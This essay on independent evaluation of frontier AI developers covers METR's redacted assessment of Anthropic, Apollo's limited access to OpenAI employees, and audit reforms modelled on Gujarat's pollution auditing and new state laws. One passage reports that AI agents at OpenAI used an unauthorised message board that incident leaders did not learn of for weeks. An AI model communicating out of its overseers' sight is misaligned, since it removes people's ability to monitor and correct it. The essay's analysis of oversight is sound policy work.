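METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, is an early test of redaction. METR said it could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

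For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right is hard to reconcile with the "narrow and predefined" categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The assessment may have had separate terms, or the categories may be broader in practice than that description suggests. Either way, readers had to take much of the argument on trust. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts would especially want to see it for themselves.

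Apollo's protection against redactions that merely hide bad news may also be weaker than it looks, because almost everything about how a developer trains a model is confidential. A developer that wanted to remove embarrassing evidence could usually cite confidentiality as a legitimate reason.

### What employees can tell an evaluator

An evaluator who reads only a company's documents may miss problems that its employees know about. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the unauthorised message board, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't know about it in July. An evaluator who had talked freely with that team might have connected the warnings.

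Apollo's agreement would make such a conversation difficult. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's researchers may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Suppose an approved employee told Apollo that staff had ignored an alarm. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it another way, such as from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

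Requiring confirmation makes sense because an employee may misremember. But the request for confirmation could reveal who talked, and employees who expect that will be careful about what they say. Private interviews, which METR has asked for, would reduce this risk. An evaluator could still check a claim against the records before publishing it, without telling the company where it came from.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the radio station that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

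### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence out of public reports. Anthropic says some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A detailed account of how one company uses AI to speed up its research could also help other developers speed up theirs, which would work against the purpose of a safety assessment.

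Confidentiality can also improve an evaluation. If evaluators could see only what they were allowed to publish, METR would have had to judge Anthropic's research without most of the evidence it found most informative. Its conclusions would have been easier to check but less likely to be right.

Evaluators could also leak a developer's secrets, especially when they work for competing companies. Anthropic gave this risk as its reason for withholding its models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one, and probed METR's public systems for weaknesses in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation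 that holds several developers' secrets will attract more attempts.

These arguments justify keeping particular facts secret, but they don't explain why the developer should decide which facts qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and giving the public a redacted version. A regulator who had seen both could say whether the redactions were reasonable. Commercial secrets also lose value with time, so an agreement could allow some of the evidence to be released after a year or two.

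Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, and concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiner. The examiner also reports to an authority that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish.

### What AI evaluation has borrowed from Gujarat

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | AI evaluation in autumn 2026 |
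|---|---|
| An outsider assigned the auditor at random | Developers choose their evaluators, and OpenAI also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| A central pool paid a fee that covered the work | METR and Transluce take no fee but use computing power or model access that developers supply |
| A separate body repeated a random 20% of the readings | The published terms include no random rechecks |
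| More accurate auditors earned more | No equivalent |
| The report went to a regulator that could shut the factory down | The report goes to the developer and, after redaction, the public |

AI evaluators have one advantage over Gujarat's auditors: several of them can tell the public when a developer has restricted their work. That helps readers judge how much to rely on a report, but they still have to guess what is missing. AI evaluation has made more progress in separating evaluators' income from developers than on the reform's other features, which it has hardly begun to adopt. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, which suggests that the gain from independent income alone may be small.

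Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One option is a levy on developers, which an independent body would pool and distribute. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would raise $50 million a year. By comparison, METR raised $71 million in commitments in six months. The pool would most help evaluators that now depend on fees and small ones that can't attract large donations. It could also pay for computing power, but it would not by itself give evaluators access to developers' systems.

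**Assignment by a third party.** If a public body or an independent foundation chose the evaluator, a developer could no longer reward leniency with another invitation. So few organisations can do the work that random assignment might send biologists to inspect a reinforcement learning run, but the third party could instead pick from the organisations qualified for each subject. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms, so that developers can't shop around for a more lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. The waiting periods address a problem Tirole saw in defence contracting, where a future job could reward a lenient official. Several contributors to their paper work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from a larger market for audits, though stricter rules on independence would also apply to them.

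**Rechecks.** A recheck rate that works for factories would be too low for AI. If an auditor in Gujarat faked the readings at 15 factories, each with an independent 20% chance of a recheck, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one fake was rechecked. For an evaluator that published two reports a year and faked both, the chance would be only 36%. Raising it to 96% would require an 80% chance of rechecking each report. With so few evaluations, it would be simpler to have a second organisation examine part of every one. That organisation would need the same access as the first, which developers have been reluctant to give even once. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, like the one that oversees company auditors in the United States.

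METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that a developer can give up its veto over publication and still protect some of its secrets. A standard contract could give every evaluator the same right to publish and let someone other than the developer decide disputed redactions. It could also protect what employees say in private. But an evaluator fully free to publish may still hesitate to do so without a guarantee of future access.

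Several American states have begun to regulate outside evaluation of AI, and Kalkar and colleagues summarise the laws. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, will require large developers to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. California's SB 813 lets organisations apply for official status as independent verifiers but doesn't require any developer to use one, and its AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut is starting a pilot in which the state itself can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems, which comes closer to taking the choice of evaluator away from developers. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce.

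A yearly audit may be too slow for this industry. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version the evaluator examined.

A mandate prevents a developer from avoiding scrutiny altogether, and it means the evaluator's presence doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill. But Gujarat's old system was also a legal mandate. The state could close a factory that failed to submit an audit, and auditors could lose their licences for lying. Factories bought the required audits, often for less than the cost of taking the measurements. Illinois risks getting the same kind of audit if developers can choose and pay their own auditors.
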